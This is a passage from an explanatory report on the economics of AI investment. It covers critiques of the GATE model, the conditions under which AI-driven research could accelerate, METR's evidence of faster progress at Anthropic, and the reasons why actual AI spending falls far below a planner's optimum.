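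The same difficulty appears over a longer period in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which compare economies where machines eventually do all tasks, almost all tasks, or at most 97% of them. At the historical pace of automation, the three economies look almost the same for 75 years, although growth explodes in the first and eventually becomes very slow in the last. An investor could not tell from decades of growth data which economy they were in.

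The value of a test also depends on when its result arrives. A developer that has to order chips and build power stations two years ahead may have committed most of the $10 trillion by then. Paying for the test is worth more when the developer can still cancel, sell or reuse what it has bought.

### What reviewers questioned

In one of two outside reviews of GATE that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub strongly recommended publication but called the fixed ρ a significant limitation. AI that now helps experienced professionals may later replace or supervise them, so the relationship between human and AI work could change as models improve. Golub thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed.

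A simple calculation supports that concern. Suppose AI's share of tasks rises from 50% to 65% while the elasticity falls from GATE's 0.61 to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. The limit on output then falls from 3.1 times its original level to about 2.7 times, despite the extra automation. If the elasticity rose instead, the next tenfold increase in compute would be worth more than GATE predicts.

Golub also questioned whether the world necessarily does too little AI research. Companies don't capture all the benefits of their research, but they also don't pay for the risks it creates, such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons. The planner would invest less if those harms were included. Jones adds that weak links may make such risks more immediate. An AI that excels only at software may do little for growth, but a criminal could use it to disable the financial system.

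Golub also asked about running costs. In GATE, a larger model reduces the compute needed for difficult tasks, yet AI companies usually charge the most per token for their largest models. Both can be true if the larger model solves a problem with far fewer tokens. Golub wanted Epoch AI to spell out this argument because it affects how much the planner should spend on training.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE was too conservative. In his review for Epoch AI, he argued that its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that works much faster or better than people. He noted that even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was far less aggressive than his own median forecast. He thought very capable AI might build chip factories faster or bypass the existing supply chain, which would make compute cheaper than it is in GATE.

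Greenblatt also pointed out that GATE sets aside no compute for research experiments, even though he thought experiments used more compute than training or useful inference did. Denain and Wu's estimates for three developers broadly support his comparison with training. Because GATE leaves out experiments, it also leaves out the better algorithms that extra compute can lead to.

Benzell and Fradkin mainly doubted the economic side of the model. They accepted that AI might advance very quickly, but not that economic output would follow within two years. In the Empiricrafting episode, both put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Much of the world's work is physical, and automating it would require robots that nobody could build in time.

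Benzell also criticised GATE's use of one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. Users have to decide how easily trimming hedges can replace driving a bus, then apply the same number to washing hair and cutting hair. He recommended a low value, since a few tasks that nothing can replace may hold back the whole economy even if most tasks are good substitutes for each other.

Competition could also waste some compute. Benzell suggested dividing GATE's training compute by five, because about five leading companies train similar models separately. On the sloping part of the automation function, this cut would reduce the share of tasks that AI can do by about 11 percentage points. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the cut would delay each level of automation by only about seven months, in line with Benzell's guess of a year at most. The duplication would still be expensive,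 because companies would pay for five training runs to get the capability of one.

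## When AI speeds up AI research

In the economic models discussed so far, an AI model pays for itself by doing work for customers or for the wider economy. It can also help build its successor by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. Developers don't sell that work, so a developer who looks only at the AI model's revenue will underestimate the return on training it.

Suppose every dollar a model earns comes with b dollars of extra earnings, in present value, from the next model, because the first one improved the research. The next model helps its own successor at the same rate. The total return on a dollar of direct earnings is then

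1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b)

The sum is $2 at b = 0.5 and $10 at b = 0.9. Doubling the return doubles the optimal budget under the logarithmic value curve and quadruples it under a power law with θ = 0.5. If b is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and the marginal rule has no solution, so the developer should keep spending until money, chips or electricity run out, or until b falls below 1.

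### The condition for acceleration

Whether the research benefit fades or grows from one model to the next depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Without its technical limit, GATE's equation for software research is

growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−φ)

S is algorithmic efficiency and R is research input. The exponent λ measures the returns to research input, and φ measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

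Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with S. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S = k · S^(λ − φ)

When AI does all the research, each improvement speeds up the next one if λ is larger than φ, but progress still slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers often write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/φ.

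How soon progress becomes explosive depends on the difference between λ and φ. If λ is larger than φ, S reaches infinity after 1/(g·(λ − φ)) years unless something else stops its growth, where g is the starting growth rate. If the difference is small, that could take decades.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also covers cases where research input doesn't keep pace with S. If a 1% gain in S leads to e% more research, the condition becomes eλ > φ. The paper defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up without any growth in compute or human labour. Automating all of AI research does not guarantee this acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly.

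### GATE's software figures

GATE uses φ = 0.32 for software. With research labour as the input, λ is 0.40, so r is 1.25 and progress would accelerate. But GATE measures research input in money and reduces λ to 0.14, which lowers r to 0.44, so progress would slow down. The last row of the table uses the lower φ that Epoch AI's documentation implies.

| Research input | λ | φ | r | Change in growth rate when S doubles |
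|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | up 6% |
| Money | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 | down 12% |
| Money, with the lower φ | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.25 | up 2% |

The labour figure suits this question better because extra money for human research may partly go into higher salaries, so doubling the budget may not double the research. A developer running AI researchers on its own chips can run twice as many whenever S doubles, at no extra cost. Other estimates of r are also above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, though the data are limited.

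Even at r = 1.25, the acceleration would be slow. Starting from GATE's growth rate of 70% a year, S would take about 24 years to reach infinity. GATE's limit on algorithmic efficiency, 10,000 times the 2025 level, would prevent even this slow acceleration. A tenfold rise in S would raise the growth rate by 20%, but it would also use up one of the four remaining orders of magnitude, which would lower the rate by 25%.

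Tasks that only people can do might also hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI research as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for each other. Suppose AI labour is unlimited on the tasks AI can do, people move to the rest, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Research input then rises with the inverse square of the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of the same AI would not raise it, because the share would stay the same. With GATE's labour figures, progress accelerates only if each 1% gain in S shrinks that share by at least 0.4%.

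Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong this feedback is today, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research and development at least 15% more productive. AI engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore still too weak to sustain acceleration, but it seems to be getting stronger, and both numbers are very uncertain.

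### Why GATE needs the whole economy to grow

In GATE, better AI models speed up AI research only indirectly, by raising world output so that the planner can spend more on research. With λ at 0.14, the extra spending has little effect. To quadruple the growth rate of S from 70% to 280% a year, the planner would have to spend about 20,000 times as much on software research. From GATE's starting point, that would be $100 trillion a year, nearly all of world output.

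Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that in GATE, algorithmic efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. They conclude that GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion as usually described, in which AI rapidly improves itself while the economy grows much more slowly.

This omission matters most for early investment. AI research employs a tiny part of the world's workforce, so AI could transform the field while doing little other work. In GATE, a training run too small to begin broad automation does not enable AI to do any new tasks, but a real developer could use the resulting model to improve the next one.

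### Whether experiments limit the pace

The condition λ > φ assumes that more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of any other research input. But testing ideas takes compute. If every useful idea needs a large experiment, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips achieves little.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this with the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, σ. In the notation used here, they get these conditions for explosive progress on fixed compute:

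- If σ is above 1, labour can make up for scarce compute, and the condition is still λ > φ.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1 − γ)λ > φ, where γ is compute's weight in research. Compute's weight would have to be below 20% if r is 1.25, or below 47% if r is 1.9.
- If σ is below 1, compute limits research however many AI researchers there are. Progress then explodes only if φ is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

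One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If compute substitutes easily for labour, developers should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

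However, larger frontier models make realistic tests more expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version that counts how many near-frontier training runs a developer could do with its research compute. The cost of such a run rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

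| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The results depend more on what the researchers count as an input than on which companies or years they include. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the 0.89 estimate is below 1, which would reverse the conclusion from raw compute. The main estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

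The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show how developers adjust that number when prices change. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure seems inconsistent with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took under 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

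The limit also depends on how much a developer can learn from small experiments. If runs a thousandth of the frontier size are informative enough, the same compute allows a thousand times as many experiments. If this advantage stays fixed, it doesn't change the condition for explosive progress. But if AI kept getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, fixed compute would hold research back less and less.

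A shortage of experiments would not necessarily reduce spending on compute. If AI makes ideas and code easy to produce, the compute to test them becomes the scarce input, and each additional dollar spent on it becomes more valuable. The developer should then move money from building better AI researchers to running more experiments, and its total budget could rise even if progress never becomes self-sustaining.

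### Algorithms that need scale

Another objection concerns how researchers estimate r. When algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, the research equation implies

r = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

Some algorithms help more at large scale, so growth in compute can inflate the measured growth of S. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the model. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient when researchers discover it, and four times as efficient after training runs have grown a thousandfold. An estimate of r based on the fourfold gain would be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips, where the gain would stay at 1.1 times.

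Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the error in AI companies' own figures is small. The companies probably compare models released a few months apart, so only a few months of growth in compute inflates the measured gain from a new algorithm. In another invented example, a company's largest run grows from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient, but at the original 10^25 FLOP they would have been 2.5 times as efficient.

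An error of that size could still determine whether r exceeds the threshold of 1. Growth rates depend on the logarithms of these gains, so the correction lowers r by about 24%. An r of 1.9 would fall to 1.4, but GATE's 1.25 would fall to 0.95, just below the threshold. More frequent comparisons would shrink the error. However, Davidson's reply applies to companies' internal measurements, and the error could be much larger in estimates from longer historical records.

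### The faster pace at Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

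The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

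Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought that causes other than AI had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models.

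If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, and if experiments matter as much as labour, researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because ideas have since become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

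These numbers fit GATE's labour exponent better than its money exponent. With the labour exponent (λ = 0.40), making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes 6 to 16 times as much research input. With the money exponent (λ = 0.14), it takes about 140 to 2,600 times as much. Self-reported speed-ups are unreliable, but the reported factor of 12 is within the first range and far below the second.

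Extra compute for experiments could explain part of the doubling too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute is fixed, but only twice as much of each if labour and compute grow together. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. If it did, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

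*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is only weak evidence against Whitfill and Wu's compute limit, because that limit would hold back a company that added AI researchers without adding compute, and Anthropic was adding both.

### Agents and pretraining loss at OpenAI

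EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its AI agents finish research tasks without human help. In October 2026, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

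The speed-up from AI agents depends on more than their success rate. If agents finish 46% of a researcher's tasks and their failures save no time, the researcher can do at most 1.85 times as much work, and less after counting the time spent checking results. The benefit could be larger if agents also do experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or smaller if the unfinished tasks are the ones holding up the project.

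OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

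This shows that OpenAI's models got better at predicting code, but not why. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If the fast decline lasted nine months, the average decline over those months and the preceding two years is about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the earlier trend. Delay can therefore explain the whole change only if OpenAI would otherwise have been improving at about that rate.

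Other measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out the opposite mismatch, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

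### From a faster pace to a higher return

METR's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI measure progress per year, but the marginal rule depends on the return per dollar, so a doubling in the pace of progress doesn't by itself show that the return has risen. Josh You estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year. If the pace doubled while spending quadrupled, each dollar bought half as much progress as before. That could still be a good investment, since a point on a capability index may be worth more to customers when models are already good.

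AI research labour can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, one researcher would spend about $5.8 million over 250 working days. To calculate the return, a developer would need to know how much progress the same money would have bought in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide R&D spending between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

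They also warn that AI might get better at AI research without getting much better at other work. Each model would then help build a successor that was even better at research, but customers would pay little more for it. Better research ability pays off only if a later model eventually does more valuable work outside the laboratory.

Faster research also makes each model obsolete sooner. Under the earlier waiting rule, a developer should train a given model once its yearly benefit reaches 2.2 times its cost, assuming algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. Doubling the exponential growth rate would make efficiency grow 36-fold a year and raise the threshold to 4.0 times the cost. A company that relies on other developers' research would therefore have more reason to wait, but a frontier developer that needs its own models to make the next algorithmic discoveries would delay those discoveries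 by waiting.

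## What investors capture, and why actual spending is far lower

GATE's planner would have invested about 24% of gross world product in AI in 2025, or $25 trillion. The companies that buy AI compute, which unlike the planner have shareholders, lenders and rivals, spent well under 1%.

### Actual spending

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five publish their accounts. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that their combined capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived equipment and buildings, rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025.

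Some of the five companies' capital expenditure buys warehouses and offices. If the 2022 level represents ordinary spending and the rest went to AI, they invested $226 billion in AI in 2025. Five smaller owners of AI data centres, including xAI, add about $38 billion, for a total of $264 billion. Counting all capital expenditure instead gives $419 billion. AI investment in 2025 was therefore about 0.24% to 0.38% of gross world product, though these figures leave out Chinese companies.

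Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts worldwide AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion, or 0.9% of world output. The estimate subtracts what the large companies spent in 2022, then adds spending by private and foreign companies. Two cross-checks, based on AI companies' profits and on government and trade data, gave similar totals.

These totals include both chips and buildings. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that equipment makes up three quarters of the cost of a data centre. Google reported 65% for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table applies both shares.

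| What the figure counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI equipment and buildings | $260–420 billion | about $1 trillion |
| Chips, servers and networking | $170–310 billion | $650–750 billion |
| Data centre buildings | $65–150 billion | $250–350 billion |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | $16 billion | about $50 billion |

OpenAI rents most of its compute, so adding the last row to the first would count many chips twice. A leading training run costs about $500 million, or about 0.05% of the 2026 total.

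GATE counts chips, chip factories, data centres and research on hardware and software as AI investment. Its starting values for 2025 add up to $305 billion, so the planner's optimum is about 80 times GATE's estimate of what the world was spending. Of the $305 billion, $200 billion pays for computing capacity, which is somewhat less than the figure in the first row of the table.

### The gap measured in chips

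The gap is much smaller in computing capacity than in dollars. GATE's adjustment costs make fast growth so expensive that spending $25 trillion entirely on chips would expand computing capacity only about sixfold in a year. The world's actual capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year.

A calculation with actual prices gives a similar result. Epoch AI's estimates of the world's computing capacity range from 10^29 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year. Expanding that capacity sixfold would cost between $0.9 trillion and $2.6 trillion at $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the cost at the New Carlisle data centre. That is roughly two to ten times what companies invested in 2025.

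This doesn't remove the gap, because a planner who faced lower prices would buy more chips. An order that large would also raise prices.

### What users and imitators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured about 2.2% of the gains from their innovations since 1948. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices and better products. Under the logarithmic value curve, a firm that captures 2.2% of the gains spends 2.2% of what the planner would. 2.2% of the planner's $25 trillion is $550 billion, more than companies invested in 2025. Low capture could therefore explain the whole gap if Nordhaus's figure applied to all AI spending.

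The low capture rate probably applies to only part of AI spending. Nordhaus measured profits above the normal return on capital, and a chip can earn a normal return without any innovation by its owner. The owner can charge for a given FLOP because only one customer can use it, whereas every rival can adopt a better algorithm at almost no cost. Low capture should therefore reduce spending on research and training much more than spending on chips.

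A developer with no imitators can also choose the wrong quality. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist who charges everyone the same price cares about the marginal customer, the one who is barely willing to buy. Let P(t, q) be the price at which the developer can sell t units of quality q. At a given level of sales, the developer improves quality until

t · ∂P(t, q)/∂q = marginal cost of quality

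The planner counts the benefit to every customer:

∫₀ᵗ ∂P(s, q)/∂q ds = marginal cost of quality

Suppose a developer has 10 million subscribers. A better model would be worth $100 more a year to the average subscriber but only $20 more to the marginal one. The developer can raise its annual price by $20 without losing anyone, so it captures $200 million of the $1 billion total annual benefit. If the model costs $500 million a year, the developer won't build it, although the planner would.

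The opposite error is also possible. If the marginal subscriber is a programmer who would pay $40 more, while the average subscriber writes emails and gains only $5, the developer can collect $400 million for an improvement worth $50 million. Most subscribers are worse off because the price rises by more than the improvement is worth to them, but they would still rather subscribe than go without.

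In Hao and Merrill's model, better quality raises every customer's willingness to pay by the same amount, so Spence's problem does not arise. However, their monopolist sells only half as many tokens as a planner would. The planner would keep selling until the price fell to the serving cost, for a total benefit of

(ω·f(q) − 2n/E)²/(2δ)

This is exactly twice the monopolist's gross profit. At θ = 0.3, the most favourable case when compute savings triple each year, the monopolist would spend about 37% as much on training as the planner. Monopoly pricing alone therefore explains a gap of less than threefold.

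### Spending to win customers from rivals

Competition can make companies spend more than they would if they acted together. Suppose two AI developers share a market worth $100 billion, and each can spend $20 billion or $40 billion on its model. If they spend the same amount, they split the market equally. If one spends more, it gets 80%. Each developer that chooses the higher budget also expands the market by $5 billion.

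| Spending | Market | Profit of A | Profit of B | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both spend $20 billion | $100 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| A spends $40 billion, B $20 billion | $105 billion | $44 billion | $1 billion | $45 billion |
| Both spend $40 billion | $110 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion |

Each developer earns more by spending $40 billion, whatever its rival does, so both spend it and their joint profit falls by half. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) uses it to explain why AI investment is so large. The extra spending costs $40 billion and raises revenue by only $10 billion, but society still gains if customers get more than $30 billion in benefits beyond what they pay.

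Glenn Loury showed in 1979 that firms racing for a single prize can spend too much on research, even if the prize equals the invention's full social value, because each firm ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1980 that such races can also make research go faster than is best for society.

A slightly more general calculation shows when racing outweighs low capture. Suppose N developers spend X dollars in total, customers pay them A·X^θ, and each developer's share of that revenue equals its share of the spending. A developer that spends x earns

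x·A·X^(θ−1) − x

Each developer raises x until another dollar adds nothing to its profit. If all of them spend the same amount, this happens when

A·X^(θ−1) · [1 − (1 − θ)/N] = 1

A single owner of the whole industry would stop when θ·A·X^(θ−1) = 1. If the industry collects a share s of the total benefit, the planner would stop when θ·A·X^(θ−1) = s. The developers therefore spend more than the planner if

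s > θ/[1 − (1 − θ)/N]

| θ | Spending by two rivals, relative to a single owner | Spending by five rivals, relative to a single owner | Capture share above which five rivals overspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 times | 19 times | 6% |
| 0.2 | 3.9 times | 6 times | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 3.2 times | 56% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 83% |

When θ is low, more compute adds little value, and most of the spending only moves customers between developers. Merali's experiments imply a θ of about 0.03 to 0.06. At those values, five developers would overspend even if they captured less than a tenth of the benefit. When θ is high, each developer's spending creates much more value for customers, and the industry spends too little unless it captures most of that value.

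### Recent models of the AI race

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses data from company accounts and disclosed deals to model firms competing for a few dominant positions. It finds that AI investment is about 1.5 times the socially efficient level, and about three times that level where customers respond less to price changes. Racing to commit money early, often with borrowed funds, also makes a bust more likely.

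If the 1.5 figure applied to the whole $1 trillion invested in 2026, the efficient amount would be about $670 billion. GATE's optimum is more than 30 times that. The models differ mostly in the future value they assign to AI. GATE assumes that AI will eventually do all human work, while the BIS model bases its estimates on the finances of today's companies.

In the contest model in BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), the sector's net surplus, or revenue minus investment and debt costs, falls as competition pushes investment higher. It could become negative if AI proves half as productive as expected and investors withdraw some of their financing.

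Competition doesn't always raise spending. In *Power Couple* (2026), a model of AI growth and renewable energy, two developers choose how capable to make their AI models and then set prices. Competition can reduce what each earns from extra capability, so a dominant developer may have a stronger reason to expand its compute. This would make sense if rivals cut prices after they invest, because customers then get more of the benefit from better models. Whether competition raises investment therefore depends on whether developers gain more by taking customers than they lose through lower prices.

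*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast developers go instead of how much they spend. Three developers each choose what share of their compute to use for capability research. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Each developer therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the risk it adds.

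In Gan's main scenario, the developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. With a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. Removing the competition for the prize would achieve over 90% of that reduction, even if developers still did not bear the full risk.

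These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of competition so that the developers choose to spend half their compute on research. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the competition first closes 69% of the gap. The common limit maximises the developers' joint gains and leaves out customers' benefits and harm to outsiders, so it isn't a social optimum. But the model shows how developers could move too fast even when each loses from a catastrophe.

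### Other reasons for caution

Potlogea and Ho consider several explanations for why actual investment is far lower than in GATE. Investors may capture little of the value, doubt that AI will automate most work, or expect governments to regulate AI or tax its profits heavily. They may also be too cautious, or see flaws in GATE that its developers missed. In GATE's simulations, undervaluing research barely changed the initial investment, and adding uncertainty about automation still left that investment at about 15% of world output.

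The earlier value curves suggest that ordinary doubts could have a much larger effect when they apply to all AI spending. $400 billion is 1.6% of $25 trillion. Under the logarithmic curve, spending falls that far if investors expect only 1.6% of the returns that the planner counts. At θ = 0.5, spending is proportional to the square of expected returns, so it falls that far if they expect 12.6% of the planner's returns. An investor who gave full automation a 50% chance and expected to keep a quarter of the gains would expect 12.5%.

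The comparison is rough because GATE's planner does not follow a single power law. The comparison also assumes that AI has no value if full automation fails, whereas GATE's uncertainty add-on guarantees the gains from automating the first 30% of tasks. Still, spillovers and uncertainty together could explain much more of the gap than GATE's simulations suggest.

Expected taxes affect optimal investment only if they change the return on the last dollar invested. If a company can deduct its investment at the same rate that it later pays on the income, the government takes the same share of the costs and the gains, and the marginal rule stays the same. A later rise in taxes lowers the return. A company that deducts a dollar of investment at 21% pays 79 cents for it after tax. If the government then takes 60% of the resulting income, the investment has to bring in about $1.98 to break even. Potlogea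 and Ho do not estimate how likely investors think such a tax is.

Risk also raises the return investors demand. In Wachter and Wachter's model of AI booms, which assumes moderate risk aversion, the extra return on shares over safe assets rises by about 3 percentage points. In the earlier calculation from wages, raising the interest rate from 5% to 8% would cut the value of achieving full automation a year earlier from about $19 trillion to about $11 trillion. This reduction is large, but far too small to explain the gap alone.

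Automation could also reduce the demand that makes investment profitable. In one scenario in BIS's annual report, workers who lose their jobs buy less, and firms stop automating because too few customers are left to buy the output. GATE has a single representative household that receives both wages and profits, so it can't produce this result.

Excessive caution is harder to assess. Potlogea and Ho suggest that people may struggle to take seriously a future that looks nothing like the past. Few fund managers want to bet alone, but conformity also encourages companies to invest when their rivals do. The BIS report finds that investors in the largest American companies now accept less compensation for risk than before the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with general caution.

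### When financing runs out

A company may stop investing before it reaches its optimum because it can't raise more money. If the most it can raise is B dollars, it spends B, even though the next dollar would return more than a dollar. If it can borrow more but only at a higher cost, it stops once the return on the next investment no longer covers that cost. S&P Global (2026) describes this as the point where an investment cycle turns.

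The largest companies used to pay for AI mostly from their own profits, but their spare cash is shrinking. According to Fitzgerald, the combined free cash flow (cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year.

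Companies are therefore turning to debt. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that selling new shares can be slow and costly, partly because it dilutes existing owners. Outstanding loans to AI companies from private credit, meaning investment funds instead of banks, have grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion. Aldasoro and colleagues project that these loans will reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030, which is still less than AI companies and their suppliers now invest in a year.

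Debt is also poorly suited to the kind of investment that GATE's planner makes. Suppose a $10 billion project has a 20% chance of returning $100 billion, and otherwise leaves chips worth $3 billion. Its expected return is $22.4 billion, more than twice its cost. A lender who wants to earn 5% on average and can claim only the chips if the project fails would have to charge R, where

0.2 × R + 0.8 × 3 = 10.5

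This gives R = $40.5 billion, an interest rate of 305%. An ordinary lender would refuse the loan. The project needs shareholders who accept an 80% chance of losing most of their money, or a company with enough other income to repay the debt.

Aldasoro and colleagues find that private lenders charge AI companies about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charge other borrowers. Share prices, by contrast, imply that AI will bring exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders underestimate the risks or shareholders overestimate the profits. Alternatively, most lenders may have claims on assets or contracts that would keep their value even if the most ambitious forecasts failed.

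AI developers have less room for error than the large technology companies. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* reports Amodei's warning that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought too much compute and revenue fell even 20% short. For a developer without another profitable business, overinvesting can be as dangerous as falling behind. Goswami argues that for a large company, falling behind threatens its existence, while overinvesting costs it only money.

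Weak revenue could therefore cut spending abruptly, as in the slowdown that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Financial links between AI companies could make the drop worse. In what BIS's report calls circular financing, a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, which promises to buy its chips or computing power. If the developer's revenue disappoints, the investor may lose both the value of its stake and future sales. Some data centre leases also have exit clauses, so the builders could lose tenants just when new ones are hardest to find.

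Past investment booms give a rough idea of how much investment an economy can finance. Goldman Sachs estimates that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies, those that most industries can use, peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. It forecasts that AI investment will reach 1.4% of world output in 2028. A fivefold increase from the 2026 level would bring AI investment to 4.5%, less than a fifth of GATE's optimum.

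### Too little investment or a faulty model

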